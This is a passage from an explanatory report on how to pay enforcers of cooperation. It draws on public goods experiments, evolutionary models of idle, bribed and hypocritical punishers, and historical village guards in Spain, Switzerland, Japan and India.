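The models assume that higher pay attracts more punishers, but Rai (2022), in *Material Benefits Crowd Out Moralistic Punishment*, found that some payments have the opposite effect. The paper reports four experiments with 1,495 people in the United States on how payment affects people's willingness to punish and what others think of those who accept it. In a game with real money, a bonus for punishing unfair offers cut willingness to punish nearly in half.

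Concern for reputation may explain why payment can make people less willing to punish. Punishing a wrongdoer at your own expense can show that you care about fairness, and accepting money for it makes that less convincing. People in Rai's experiments thought paid punishers had worse characters. Willingness to punish recovered when the payment was large enough, or when Rai told participants that punishing for pay would still show moral virtue.

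This result seems to conflict with the later study by Alam and Rai, in which a bonus of only 5 cents made people punish more, so a large payment can't explain the difference. Punishers in the later study made decisions over eight rounds, which may have made the bonus feel more like a normal part of the game, but neither study tested that explanation.

If Rai's result extends to wages, a small tax could be worse than none, because the wage it funds might discourage people who would have punished out of principle and still be too low to attract anyone else. The models can't produce this effect because their players have no reputation to protect.

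A fixed fee may not have the same effect as a bonus. In *You Are In Charge*, Engel and Zhurakhovska (2016) tested a fixed fee in a repeated public goods game with four contributors and a fifth player who alone could punish. Besides the fee, the fifth player had extra money to spend on punishment or keep. This player gained nothing from the contributions, so someone interested only in earnings would never have punished anyone.

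Yet 72% of these outsiders were willing to punish free-riders at their own expense. They were more likely to punish players who contributed little, and they also considered how far a player fell short of the group's average contribution from the previous round. Calling the outsiders "public officials" or "judges" made them respond more strongly to low contributions and rely less on their personal attitudes toward other people's earnings. Engel and Zhurakhovska attribute this to a sense of duty that comes with holding an office.

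These are the most encouraging results for salaried punishers. Many people evidently don't need a financial reason to punish defectors. But 28% of the outsiders took the fee and did nothing, and a community that hired one of them as its only punisher would have no protection. Engel and Zhurakhovska also didn't test punishers paid from fines, so their experiment can't show which form of pay produces better punishers.

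### How much of this applies to a tax?

Only Dickson and colleagues compare punishers who earn a salary with punishers who earn income from penalties. The other experiments change something else about the punisher's pay or motives, and most use games without a common pool.

| Study | What it compares | Game | Relevance to the choice between tax and fines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dickson and colleagues | A fixed salary and income from penalties | Public goods game | Direct, for willingness to help the punisher |
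| Xiao | Punishers who can and can't profit | Sender–receiver game | Indirect, for what a fine communicates |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | Punishment that may benefit the punisher or a bystander | Choice between two projects | Indirect, because nobody receives the fee |
| Alam and Rai | A bonus per punishment and no bonus | Mostly sharing $20 | Indirect, because no punisher is on a salary |
| Rai | A bonus for punishing and no bonus | Punishing unfair offers | Indirect, for who is willing to punish |
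| Engel and Zhurakhovska | Different titles for an outsider on a fixed fee | Public goods game | Shows that salaried outsiders punish, with no comparison to fines |

A bonus, like pay from fines, lets the punisher earn more by punishing more. But in Alam and Rai's game, the money that Player 1 loses doesn't go to the punisher. A punisher who kept the $10 would have a much stronger incentive to punish than one who gets 5 cents, and Player 1 might find it more offensive. The bonus experiments may therefore understate the problem with paying punishers from fines.

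It is harder to infer that a salary solves the problem. Neither an unpaid punisher nor a salaried one earns more by imposing another fine, so people might trust them equally. But people might also think a salaried punisher is only there for the money. Alam and Rai replicated their basic finding in a public goods game, which makes it less likely that the effect of a bonus is limited to sharing $20, but that game didn't test a salary either.

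Who provides the salary may also matter. People who pay a tax for a guard may feel entitled to the guard's protection and be more willing to help. Or they may resent the tax, particularly if the guard is exempt from contributing. These experiments don't separate people's reactions to the guard receiving a salary from their reactions to funding it.

If tax-paid punishers do keep the moral force of a fine, cooperation could be easier to sustain. Suppose that in the five-player example, defectors feel disapproval worth 0.1 to them in addition to any fines. The fines then need to outweigh only 0.3 of the 0.4 saved by not contributing. Punishers can keep defectors out when they make up 37.5% of the population instead of 50%, and the highest cost at which cooperation survives rises from about 0.79 to 0.88. However, the 0.1 is hypothetical, and none of the experiments measures disapproval in units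 that would fit the model.

Pay is only one influence on whether people accept an authority. *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (Grossman and Baldassarri, 2012) found that groups in Uganda contributed more under an authority they had elected than under one chosen by lottery. *Behavioural Responses to Unfair Institutions* (Columbus, Feld and colleagues, 2023), an online public goods experiment with 1,038 people, found that biased enforcement made people less likely to follow the rules. A community might gain more from electing its guards or letting people inspect their decisions than from changing how it pays them. Dickson and colleagues' results suggest that openness and a salary work best together.

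## Do paid punishers punish the right people?

A salary may make people trust a punisher more, but it doesn't ensure that the punisher does the job. The tax-funded models define a punisher as someone who fines every defector and nobody else. A real guard could take the salary without working, let offenders off for a bribe, or enforce a rule on others while breaking it.

### The punisher who does nothing

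In Lee and colleagues' payoff formula for punishers, the cost of watching and punishing, G_P, is the only term that depends on doing the job. A player who takes the wage but never watches anyone would therefore earn

rcN_C/N + NT/(N_P + 1) − T

An idle punisher earns G_P more than an honest one, whatever the others do. In the earlier group of three cooperators, one defector and one punisher, with a punishment cost of 0.70, an honest punisher ended with 1.9, while an idle one would end with 2.6. The defector would also gain, ending with 1.6 instead of 1.4.

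Idle punishers also out-earn everyone else. They save the 0.4 that contributing costs a cooperator, and unlike defectors they draw a wage and pay no fines, because punishers in this model don't fine each other. If a well-mixed population starts with even a few of them, they take over. Everyone then draws the wage, nobody contributes, and each player's tax comes straight back, so the average payoff is 0. With honest punishers it was 0.21. (These figures, like the other worked examples, were calculated for this reference.)

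A brief search found no tax-funded model that includes a punisher who takes the pay but doesn't punish. *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population* has two kinds of punisher, one that contributes and one that doesn't, but both punish. Real people may be less inclined to idle. Engel and Zhurakhovska found that authorities with no financial reason to punish still did a reliable job.

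Tax-paid punishers also have some financial interest in deterrence, because they share the common pool. Each defector who starts contributing adds 0.6 to a punisher's share, so a punisher would have to convert two defectors to recover a cost of 0.70. But if the group has another punisher, it is cheaper to let that person punish instead. Second-order free-riding, which the tax removed among taxpayers, then returns among the punishers.

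In this model, the threat of being sacked wouldn't give idle punishers a reason to work, because they would be no worse off if they went back to contributing. Anyone can become a punisher, so people keep taking the job until it pays no better than cooperating.

Dismissal works only if the community limits the number of posts and someone notices when a punisher is idle. Suppose each group of five has one punisher, and the fine is large enough for that punisher to keep the other four contributing. With the same tax and cost, the punisher earns 2.5 and each cooperator 1.2. A punisher who idles gains 0.70 in one game but, if dismissed, loses 1.3 in every game after that. A cap on hiring would therefore make the job worth keeping and prevent the excess of punishers seen earlier.

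### Supervisors who take bribes

Modellers have given more attention to bribery. *Supervised cooperation on interdependent public goods games* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two-lattice design as the model of corrupt tax officials. Each referee on one lattice supervises a group of five players on the other.

A fair referee receives a fixed fee and takes a fraction of what each defector got from the pool. A corrupt referee gives up the fee and collects a fixed bribe from each defector instead.

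Without referees, cooperators on this lattice need a synergy factor of about 3.74 to survive. The table shows how much supervision lowers that threshold when the fee is 0.5.

| Fine, as a share of the defector's income from the pool | Bribe | Synergy factor at which cooperators appear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 2.2 |

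Doubling the bribe helped cooperators more than raising the fine from 20% to 50%. With a bribe of 0.4, cooperators survived at synergy factors between 2.2 and 2.4 even though every referee was corrupt. Fair referees appeared only when the synergy factor reached 2.4.

As with the tax officials, a bribe makes defecting more expensive. A bribe of 0.4 has roughly the same effect as raising the synergy factor from 2.25 to 3.75, just above the 3.74 threshold. Ling and colleagues also found that cooperators and fair referees form overlapping clusters. Where everyone cooperates, corrupt referees earn nothing, so they tend to copy fair ones.

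The finding that bribes can hurt defectors as much as fines depends on the model's assumption that the fine is a share of income and the bribe is a fixed amount. At a synergy factor of 2.7, a group with one cooperator gives each member 0.54. A 20% fine would take 0.11, but the bribe takes 0.2. A sensible defector would refuse to pay the bribe and accept the fine, but the model doesn't allow this. If defectors could refuse, none would pay a bribe larger than the fine, and corruption could only weaken deterrence.

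Higher pay made referees honest without necessarily making players cooperate. In one comparison, the synergy factor was 2.5, the fine was 10% and the bribe was 0.1, so a corrupt referee could collect at most 0.5 from five defectors. With a fee of 0.3, all the referees were corrupt. With a fee of 0.7, they were all fair, but the players defected, so the pool was empty and the 10% fine took nothing from them. The model's assumptions also favor fair referees. Monitoring costs them nothing, so they have no reason to idle, and their fee doesn't come out of the players' earnings.

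Tax-paid punishers don't keep the fines, so they gain from even a small bribe. If defectors could avoid each fine of 0.2 by paying a bribe of 0.1, defecting would remain worthwhile unless the whole population were punishers, which would leave no cooperators.

### Can corruption pay for the police?

In *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers*, Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2019) reach a more favourable conclusion about bribes in a well-mixed population. Their punishers contribute to the common pool, pay an ongoing cost for monitoring, and receive no wage. Punishers who never take bribes lose out to cooperators who don't punish, and defectors take over.

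Bribes can sustain these punishers. In an example with groups of five, a synergy factor of 3 and a standing cost of 0.5, every defector pays each punisher a bribe of 0.4, which every punisher accepts. Cooperators, defectors and punishers then rise and fall in an endless cycle. This is the same cycle that fine-funded punishment produces, because the bribe works exactly like a fine that the punisher keeps. When defectors offer the bribe only 80% of the time, and otherwise pay a fine that nobody receives, the swings grow. If punishers receive only 0.2 of the 0.4, a lone punisher among defectors can't cover the costs of watching and contributing, and everyone ends up defecting.

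Liu and colleagues also find that all three strategies can settle into a steady mixture, but only if punishers expect to receive more in bribes than defectors expect to lose through bribes and fines combined. Cash bribes can't meet this condition, because the punisher can't receive more than the defector hands over. In their example, the defector gives up 0.1 and the punisher receives 0.8, which might describe a favour that is easy for the briber to do.

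Bribery helps only by giving an income to punishers who would otherwise have none. Tax-paid punishers already have an income, so bribery would mainly make defecting cheaper.

The experimental evidence is less encouraging than either model. Liu and colleagues cite work by Muthukrishna and colleagues in which the possibility of bribery significantly reduced contributions, and giving leaders more power reduced them further. Anti-corruption measures worked in some conditions but made things worse where leaders were weak and the common pool was less productive. *Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors* (2022), another well-mixed model, suggests that corruption weakens cooperation when cooperators are more inclined than defectors to offer bribes.

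Heavier punishment doesn't reliably sustain cooperation when players can corrupt the punishing institution. *Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (2013) adds such players to a model with both pool and peer punishment. A harsher institution strengthened pool punishers when there was no corruption, but with corruption a severe institution became unstable and cooperation declined, partly because pool punishers had suppressed the peer punishers who could have taken over. When the institution's fines were a tenth as large, peer punishers emerged and largely maintained cooperation.

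### Punishers who don't follow the rule

In some models, "corruption" instead means punishing others for defecting while defecting oneself. By that definition, tax-paid punishers are corrupt whenever the game's rules exempt them from contributing.

*Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) examines when punishers who cooperate can replace those who don't. Its model uses the prisoner's dilemma in a well-mixed population. Cooperators make a small payment to every punisher they meet, which could represent higher status or a tax.

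Three outcomes can be stable. In the first, everyone defects. In the second, defecting punishers take over, sometimes alongside ordinary cooperators. In the third, which Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin call "righteousness", most of the population are cooperative punishers. Righteousness requires that punishers are paid, and that both ordinary defectors and defecting punishers lose more from punishment than they gain by defecting.

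In the simulations, a population of trusting cooperators didn't become righteous directly. It fell into defection or corruption, though a corrupt population could later become righteous if its members punished defecting punishers severely enough. This supports the earlier case for making tax-paid punishers contribute, since exempting them rules out the penalty that stops them from defecting. But both kinds of punisher in this model still punish, so it doesn't address idleness.

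### One punisher for one round

Experiments with a single human punisher show what people do when the rules don't make them punish defectors. O'Gorman, Henrich and van Vugt, in *Constraining free-riding in public goods games*, recruited 136 students at the University of Kent. Players joined a new group of four each round and could put up to 20 units into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the group.

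After six rounds without punishment, some players played six more the same way, while others could all punish each other. In the remaining sessions, after everyone had contributed, a computer picked one member of each group as the only one who could punish. Punishers spent their own money, and each unit they spent took three units from the target.

One punisher raised contributions about as much as four did. Compared with no punishment, contributions were 5.5 units higher with a single punisher and 6.2 higher when everyone could punish, and the 0.7-unit gap could easily be due to chance. Groups with a single punisher also earned about 6 units more per player than groups where everyone could punish, because they wasted less on duplicate punishments.

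They still earned 5.5 units less per player than groups without punishment. O'Gorman and colleagues expect that groups with punishment would eventually earn more, since earnings without it fell by about 1 unit per round while earnings with it held steady. Six rounds were too few to test this.

Sole punishers didn't shirk, although punishing cost them money and they would never knowingly meet the same people again. They used 57% of their opportunities to punish, compared with 39% when everyone could punish. They also took more from players who had contributed less. The design left them little opportunity for hypocrisy, because nobody knew who would be the punisher until after the contributions were made.

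### Thirty rounds in power

In *Abuse of power*, Hoeft and Mill (2024) removed that protection. They put 384 people in groups of four that stayed together for 30 rounds, and in each group one randomly chosen member was the only punisher throughout. The game had the same 20 units and the same return from the pool. Punishing was free, and punishers couldn't keep unused punishment points, so they gained nothing directly by holding back.

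Hoeft and Mill count it as abuse when someone punishes a contribution larger than their own. Over 83% of punishers did this at least once. On average, punishers contributed 9.4 units and everyone else 16.2.

The two experiments differ from each other, and from the tax-funded model, in ways that affect what they can show.

| | Time as punisher | Contribution to the pool | Cost of punishing | Pay for the job |
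| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O’Gorman and colleagues | One round | Chosen before learning the role | The punisher's own money | None |
| Hoeft and Mill | All 30 rounds | Chosen while holding the role | None | None |
| Tax-paid punishers in Lee and colleagues' model | Until another strategy pays better | None | A standing cost | An equal share of the tax |

Neither experiment tests the effect of paying punishers a wage. The contrast between them suggests that people abuse the role when they know they will keep it, but the cost of punishing also differed, and O'Gorman and colleagues didn't measure abuse in the same way.

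The punishers in the longer experiment concentrated on the lowest contributors and enforced their standards consistently. A contribution that had once led to punishment did so again about 90% of the time. The people they punished contributed more afterwards. But the punishers demanded more than they gave. Half the time or more, they still punished people who had contributed three quarters of what they had.

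Even so, the group profited from this arrangement, and a community could reasonably prefer a hypocritical punisher to none. At the average contributions, the punisher earned 39.6 units per round and the others 32.8 before any deductions. If nobody had contributed, everyone would have earned 20.

It could also decide that a guard who keeps watch has earned the right to contribute less. Hoeft and Mill reject this defence because, in a related study of theirs, people in every role thought it inappropriate for punishers to contribute less than others. But those people hadn't agreed to an exemption in advance, and taxpayers who hire a guard might.

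### Letting people see, and letting them vote

Making contributions visible reduced abuse only when punishers were very powerful. In half the groups, Hoeft and Mill showed everyone what each member, including the punisher, had contributed. The other groups saw only the total. Hoeft and Mill also gave some punishers 30 points per round, enough to remove the gain from free-riding, and others 120, enough to wipe out everyone's earnings.

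| Punisher's power | What the others saw | Abused power at least once | Rounds with abuse, among those who abused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 points | Total only | 88% | 61% |
| 30 points | Each contribution | 83% | 53% |
| 120 points | Total only | 83% | 77% |
| 120 points | Each contribution | 79% | 45% |

The drop from 77% to 45% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the drop from 61% to 53% could be. Group members could not punish or replace the punisher, so any effect of visibility had to come from shame, a sense of responsibility or something similar. In a community that can dismiss its guard, the same information might have a larger effect.

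Elections let voters dismiss a punisher, but they don't reliably produce punishers who follow their own rules. In an extension of their experiment, Engel and Zhurakhovska found that elected judges reacted more strongly to violations, which makes idleness less likely. But Hoeft and Mill cite work by Castillo and Hamman in which democratically appointed punishers still contributed less than they should have. Voters can elect a keen enforcer who also free-rides, particularly if they can't see what the enforcer contributes.

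### Who has time to keep watch?

Votes and published accounts help only if people make the effort to use them. Kamei and colleagues built this effort into their experiment on civic engagement, which had 480 students in groups of 24.

At the start of each of 15 periods, players had 40 seconds to solve puzzles. Puzzles about consumers earned them money. Puzzles about politicians earned them nothing, but made it more likely that the group would have fines in that period. The group had no chance of getting fines if it solved 10 or fewer political puzzles. Each further puzzle raised the probability by 1/30, so 40 puzzles guaranteed fines. The players then chose how much to give to the public sector. If the group had fines, contributing the full amount was the most profitable choice.

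Each player earned 258 points if everyone contributed the ideal amount and 100 if nobody contributed. One more political puzzle was therefore worth about 5 points to the person who solved it and 126 to the whole group. Solving it meant giving up a private puzzle worth 10 points in some sessions and 22 in others. The choice between puzzles is itself a public goods game, and a selfish player would leave the political puzzles to others.

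| Cost of a political puzzle | Could players see and rate others' efforts? | Puzzles solved per period | Periods with fines | Contributions, as a share of the ideal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | Yes | 28.8 | 61% | 65% |
| 10 points | No | 25.9 | 43% | 49% |
| 22 points | Yes | 20.4 | 40% | 46% |
| 22 points | No | 17.0 | 24% | 34% |

In some sessions, players could see and rate each other's efforts in circles of six. Most people did some civic work in every version, and their efforts didn't fade over the 15 periods, even though contributions to public goods usually do. But even in the best version, groups had no fines in almost two fifths of periods, and contributions in those periods fell to about 13% of the ideal.

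The experiment shows that people will make an effort to have an accountable authority. Because the fines were automatic, it doesn't show whether that effort would stop a human punisher from idling or taking bribes.

It may also make vigilance look easier to sustain than it is. *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (Lee, Iwasa and colleagues, 2019) models institutions that punish free-riders. People in the model are tempted to skip the cost of monitoring and take the institution's honesty for granted, and corruption then breaks out again. Ulf Dieckmann, one of the modellers, warns in a summary by IIASA (2019), an Austrian research institute, that costly vigilance must continue "even when corruption levels appear to be low".

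The students had less chance to become complacent, because the fines depended on new effort every period and any lapse could cost them money within minutes. People have much less reason to check on a village guard who has been honest for years, and they may take a long time to find out that the guard has stopped working.

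## How have real communities paid their guards?

Villages that share water, pasture or forest have used guards for centuries, and several paid them from both a levy and fines. Many of the best-documented cases are in *Governing the Commons*, in which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied Spanish irrigation communities, Swiss and Japanese mountain villages and irrigation societies in the Philippines. FAO's *12.4 The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, from a study by the economists Jean-Marie Baland and Jean-Philippe Platteau, adds two cases from India.

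| Place | Who kept watch | Income from the community | Income from offenders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valencia and nearby irrigation areas, Spain | Ditch-riders and guards | Farmers' water fees | A share of the fines |
| Törbel, Switzerland | A village official | None mentioned | Half of the fines |
| Japanese mountain villages | "Detectives", hired or serving in turn | No wage mentioned | Cash and sake |
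| Kottapalle, India: fields | Field guards | A salary below a labourer's wage | All small fines and a percentage of large ones |
| Kottapalle, India: water | "Common irrigators" | A levy on each acre | None mentioned |
| Almora district, India | Forest guards | A salary that could fall if offences were common | None mentioned |

Ostrom chose the Spanish, Swiss, Japanese and Philippine communities because their institutions had lasted, each for more than 100 years. They show that a village can let its guards keep fines for centuries without its institutions collapsing, but we can't learn from them how many other villages tried the same thing and gave it up.

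### A penny a day

The fullest record of offences comes from Castellón, an irrigation area organised much like Valencia's. In its two surviving books of fines, the historian Thomas Glick found 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486. Guards brought about two thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. The syndic, the official in charge of the canal, received two thirds of each fine, and the accuser the other third.

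About 42% of the cases involved attempts to get water illegally, or roughly 200 a year. Ostrom estimates that Castellón's 1,000 or so households each had about 25 chances a year to steal water. On that estimate, the recorded rate of theft was 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three out of four thefts, farmers would have obeyed the rule about 97% of the time.

In this situation, the fine-funded punishers in the five-player example go out of business. Castellón's guards could hardly have lived on fines either. The rules allowed heavy fines, but those actually charged were a few pennies at most, so the accuser's third was around a penny. If a single guard had brought all the guards' cases in 1443, he would have earned less than a penny a day from them. The guards presumably had another income, and in the Spanish systems that Ostrom describes, water fees paid for the guards.

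The low fines are also surprising because Landes and Posner expected enforcers who keep the fines to enforce too much, and the syndic had a two-thirds share and could legally charge more. One likely restraint was that syndics in this region answered to the people they fined. In Valencia, farmers elected the syndic every two or three years, and anyone with a complaint could take it to a public water court that met every Thursday outside the cathedral. Ostrom adds that low fines kept the guards from antagonising farmers who normally followed the rules.

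### How can a fine of a few pennies deter anyone?

Castellón's fines should have been too small to deter theft, according to the public goods models. Stealing water in a dry season could save a whole crop, and Ostrom reports that fines in all her long-lasting cases were rarely more than a small fraction of what an offender could gain.

Part of the explanation is that people caught stealing faced penalties besides the fine. The guard also stopped the theft, and the neighbours soon heard about it. The larger part, in Ostrom's account, is that most farmers were willing to obey as long as others did too. She calls this "quasi-voluntary compliance", a term from Margaret Levi's work on taxpayers, who pay willingly when they believe that others are paying and that the state will force those who don't. An arrest reassures honest farmers that others aren't taking advantage of them, and a small fine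 does this about as well as a large one.

If Ostrom is right, the payoff formulas overstate how much punishment a real community needs. Players in those formulas have no wish to cooperate, so punishers must make defecting unprofitable for all of them. Castellón's guards had to deal with only a minority. Two thirds of the people fined in a year appeared in the book only once.

Nobody measured the farmers' willingness to comply, which weakens her explanation. Low fines and high compliance would also occur together if neighbours' contempt was a very heavy penalty.

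### Cows and sake

In Törbel, a village of about 600 people, a rule of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined villagers who exceeded this limit, and the official kept half of each fine. The job can't have taken much effort, since the village already had to count the cows each family sent in order to divide up the summer's cheese.

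Törbel's arrangement fits the lattice model, in which a tax is worth having only if monitoring is expensive. Where a village already counts the cows for another reason, half of an occasional fine may be enough to pay for enforcement. Ostrom gives no count of offences for Törbel, but she notes that reports of overgrazing on Swiss common pastures are rare.

In the Japanese villages that Margaret McKean studied, detectives patrolled the commons every day in pairs on horseback, looking for people who cut grass or timber out of season. A detective who caught an occasional offender could demand cash and sake on the spot and keep them. The village took the illegal harvest, and the offender had to pay the village a separate fine to get back any confiscated tools and horses. For serious or repeated offences, the village could cut off contact with a household or, in the end, banish it.

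The sake that offenders gave the detective who caught them was a fine rather than a bribe because everyone knew about the payment and approved of it. Detectives also served in teams that were jointly responsible for their conduct, and in many villages men took turns in the post. Despite these safeguards, there were abuses. According to FAO, the most important was that young detectives ignored repeated offences in return for sexual favours.

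The detectives' pay depended on offences, so their income rose and fell with the season. Impatient villagers broke in more often just before the official opening day for cutting a plant, and the detectives then received plenty of sake. There are no offence rates for these villages, although Ostrom describes compliance as very high.

The detectives did not treat every offender alike. One of them came upon thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles for their vegetables in a closed forest. The cutters believed the headman had set the opening day too late and their crops would die. The village made them donate to its school, and the detective got no sake. During the Depression of the 1930s, inspectors in another village kept quiet about widespread theft because they knew people were desperate. The tax-paid punisher in the models has no such discretion and fines every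 defector the same amount.

### One village, two kinds of pay

Kottapalle, in Andhra Pradesh, comes closest to a direct comparison, because the same village council used both methods in the years Robert Wade studied it. Its field guards protected crops from thieves and stray animals. The council set their salary below a farm labourer's daily wage so that they would have a strong reason to collect fines. The guards kept all the small fines and a fixed percentage of the larger ones. The fine for an animal caught in the fields at night was about a day's wages.

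The common irrigators, who shared out water among the rice fields, lived on a levy charged by the acre. Farmers paid them in kind after the first harvest.

Wade's account, as FAO relays it, explains the low salary but not why the two jobs were paid differently. One possible reason is that if a farmer refused to pay, the irrigators could interrupt the water to that farmer's fields the following year until the crop suffered. Field guards had no equivalent threat, because keeping cattle out of the valley protects everyone's crops, including those of people who haven't paid. Fines also suit a job that consists of catching offenders. An irrigator mostly moves water, and might neglect that work if paid from fines.

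The council limited the risk that field guards would fine people for profit. It set the standard fine itself, and when a guard seized many animals at once, it heard the case and decided the amount. It also appointed the guards each year and could drop anyone whose work had been poor. It hired them only for the months it needed them, and Lee and colleagues' model has no such limit.

The villagers, who knew their guards well, saw a use for both kinds of pay. But the two groups of workers did different jobs, so we can't tell from this village which kind worked better.

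### What makes a guard look?

A paid guard may still prefer to stay at home. FAO uses a simple game between a guard and a resource user to explain why hired guards reduce theft but seldom end it. A version for a single turn at the water, with figures made up for this report, shows how the guard's pay affects the game.

Suppose a farmer gains g by stealing water and loses F if caught. The guard chooses whether to watch, at a cost of c, and earns a reward b for each thief. To keep things simple, a guard who watches always catches the thief. If m is the chance that the guard watches and s is the chance that the farmer steals, then

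stealing pays if g > mF

watching pays if sb > c

Suppose that F is larger than g and b is larger than c. If farmers never stole, the guard would gain nothing by watching and would stop. Once the guard had stopped, farmers would start to steal, and watching would pay again. The only balance is for both to act some of the time, with

m = g/F and s = c/b

Suppose a theft is worth 10 to the farmer, the fine is 30, and watching costs the guard 1. If the guard keeps a third of the fine, as accusers did in Castellón, the reward for catching a theft is 10. The guard then watches a third of the time, and the farmer steals on one turn in ten.

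In this game, a heavier fine reduces theft only when the guard gets some of it, because the formula for theft includes the guard's reward but not the fine. If the reward stays at 10 while the fine doubles to 60, farmers steal as often as before and the guard watches half as much. If the guard instead keeps a third of the larger fine, the reward doubles to 20 and theft falls to one turn in twenty.

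A guard whose fixed salary is guaranteed gains nothing by watching, so the guard never watches and everyone steals. The threat of dismissal can replace a share in the fines as a reason to watch. If the job is worth 100 to the guard, and the villagers discover one missed theft in ten and dismiss the guard for it, the guard loses 10 on average for each missed theft, and theft again settles at one turn in ten.

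At Castellón's recorded theft rate of 0.8%, a guard would need a reward 125 times the cost of watching one farmer's turn. Riding along a canal past many gates lowers the cost per gate, but a penny was probably still too little. Fear of dismissal, pride in the job and complaints from other farmers must have provided much of the guards' motivation. The game also requires a fine larger than the gain from theft, and Castellón's fines did not exceed that gain.

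Sometimes nobody has to pay a guard. Where farmers take turns irrigating, the next farmer in line waits by the gate. Each farmer's presence stops the other from cheating, whether by running over time or by starting early. Both are there to irrigate anyway, so the watching takes almost no extra effort.

### Pay that falls when offences rise

Some forest councils in Almora, in the Himalayan foothills, gave each guard a section of forest and cut the guard's salary if there were many violations there. If there were too many, the council could refuse to pay and dismiss the guard. This gave guards the opposite incentive from being paid out of fines.

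Such a guard may hide offences instead of preventing them. The councils could check for this, because freshly cut grass and branches showed when a guard hadn't been watching. Checking would be harder in a fishery, where a stolen fish leaves no visible trace.

In a 1994 study, Arun Agrawal examined six of these villages. Three had forests in good or excellent condition, and three had forests in poor to fair condition. Villages that spent more on watching and punishing were more likely to have kept their forest. Six villages is a very small sample, and the causation could run both ways, since a village with a valuable forest has more reason to guard it.

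Even the well-guarded forests had regular offences, with villagers grazing animals, cutting fodder and occasionally felling trees. Guards were often absent, and even when present, they couldn't see every section at once. FAO treats this as a real example of the balance in the guard game, with some theft and some watching.

Guards could also be biased. Where they or the council favoured the dominant castes, Brahmins could break the rules freely, and people from the lowest castes, out of resentment, broke them as often as they could. None of the payment schemes in the table would have removed this bias. Paying guards a share of fines might make it worse, if they found it easier to collect from people with little power to complain.

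### Do hired guards make a difference?

S. Y. Tang's broader survey covers irrigation systems, most of them in Asia. FAO reports how many of these systems had farmers who routinely followed the rules.

| Who owned the system | Guards? | Systems where farmers routinely followed the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Farmers | Yes | 13 of 14 |
| Farmers | No | 5 of 11 |
| Government | Yes | 7 of 11 |

Among the farmer-owned systems, a gap as large as 13 of 14 versus 5 of 11 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time (calculated for this reference). The gap between farmers' guards and government guards is smaller and could easily be due to chance. But Tang found that farmers' own guards were more likely to punish offenders, which FAO attributes to the poor incentives of guards in the government systems.

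These figures don't prove that hiring a guard improves behaviour, because Tang did not control for the size of the irrigation systems, which affects whether they have guards. In a Philippine survey that FAO cites from work by Weissing and Ostrom, 20% of systems under 50 hectares had formal guards, as did 45% of medium-sized systems and 70% of those over 100 hectares. If large systems are harder to keep in order, Tang's comparison understates the effect of guards. It would overstate the effect if the communities that managed to hire a guard already cooperated well.

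The Philippine figures suggest that guards become worth paying for as the group sharing a canal grows. In a small system, everybody can see the canal. In a larger group, each member has less reason to keep watch on everyone's behalf, and a paid guard solves that problem. But farmers in the survey tended to patrol their own canals even where they also had guards.

### Where the power to tax came from

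Several irrigation communities could make everyone pay, as the tax-funded models assume, because they controlled the water each farmer needed. Second-order free-riding was hard because farmers who refused to pay could lose their water. In Alicante, farmers have to present scrip, a kind of ticket, to receive water, and on three rotations a year the community collects its tax when they apply for it. Kottapalle's irrigators cut off water to people who hadn't paid.

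Alicante's irrigation community also had income that did not come from taxes. From 1926 it owned the rights to about 90 hours of water in each rotation, and it auctioned these hours to help cover its running costs.

Few of these levies were uniform. Spanish farmers who received more water paid a larger share of the fees, Kottapalle charged by the acre, and labour and fees for Törbel's pasture usually depended on how many cattle each owner sent. Unlike a uniform tax, a charge per cow discourages owners from sending more cattle, whoever receives the money.

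FAO's *8. The Regulated Common Property*, from the same study, makes this point about fishing boats. In its model, two fishermen who each look after their own profit run a third more boats than would earn them the most together. With many fishermen, there are nearly twice as many boats as would earn the group the most. A tax on each boat can correct this, since an owner can reduce the bill only by running fewer boats. Such a tax could also pay for a guard and reduce the guard's work.

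The Philippine irrigation societies known as *zanjeras* paid their officials with a few plots of land set aside at the far end of the canal, where water arrives last. An official who let farmers upstream take too much would have lost their own crop.

### Guards who also farm

Guards in these communities were rarely outsiders like the punishers in the models. Valencia's syndic had to own and farm land on the canal. In Murcia and Orihuela, farmers nominated the guards, who usually came from the stretch of canal they watched. In some Japanese villages, every eligible man took a turn as a detective, which amounts to a uniform tax in days of work. This rotation also resembles the lottery that Chen and colleagues proposed, except that every eligible man was certain to serve. The hired guards in Kottapalle and Almora were closer to the models' outside punishers, though they answered to a village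 council that could replace them.

This makes it hard to use the historical cases as evidence for exempting punishers from contributing. A guard who farms loses when others steal and has to live among the people he fines. Such guards might behave well because of their pay, their stake in the harvest or their neighbours' opinion of them, and the three nearly always occur together.

In Grossman and Baldassarri's experiment in Uganda, elected authorities did better than ones picked by lottery, which supports Ostrom's view that accountability matters. But the experiment was about how people respond to an enforcer, not how an enforcer should be paid.

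A stake in the resource also gives the guard a reason to steal. When drought struck the Japanese village of Shiwa, its water guards were as tempted as anyone to open the dikes for their own fields. The village stopped relying on them, and all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the drought ended.
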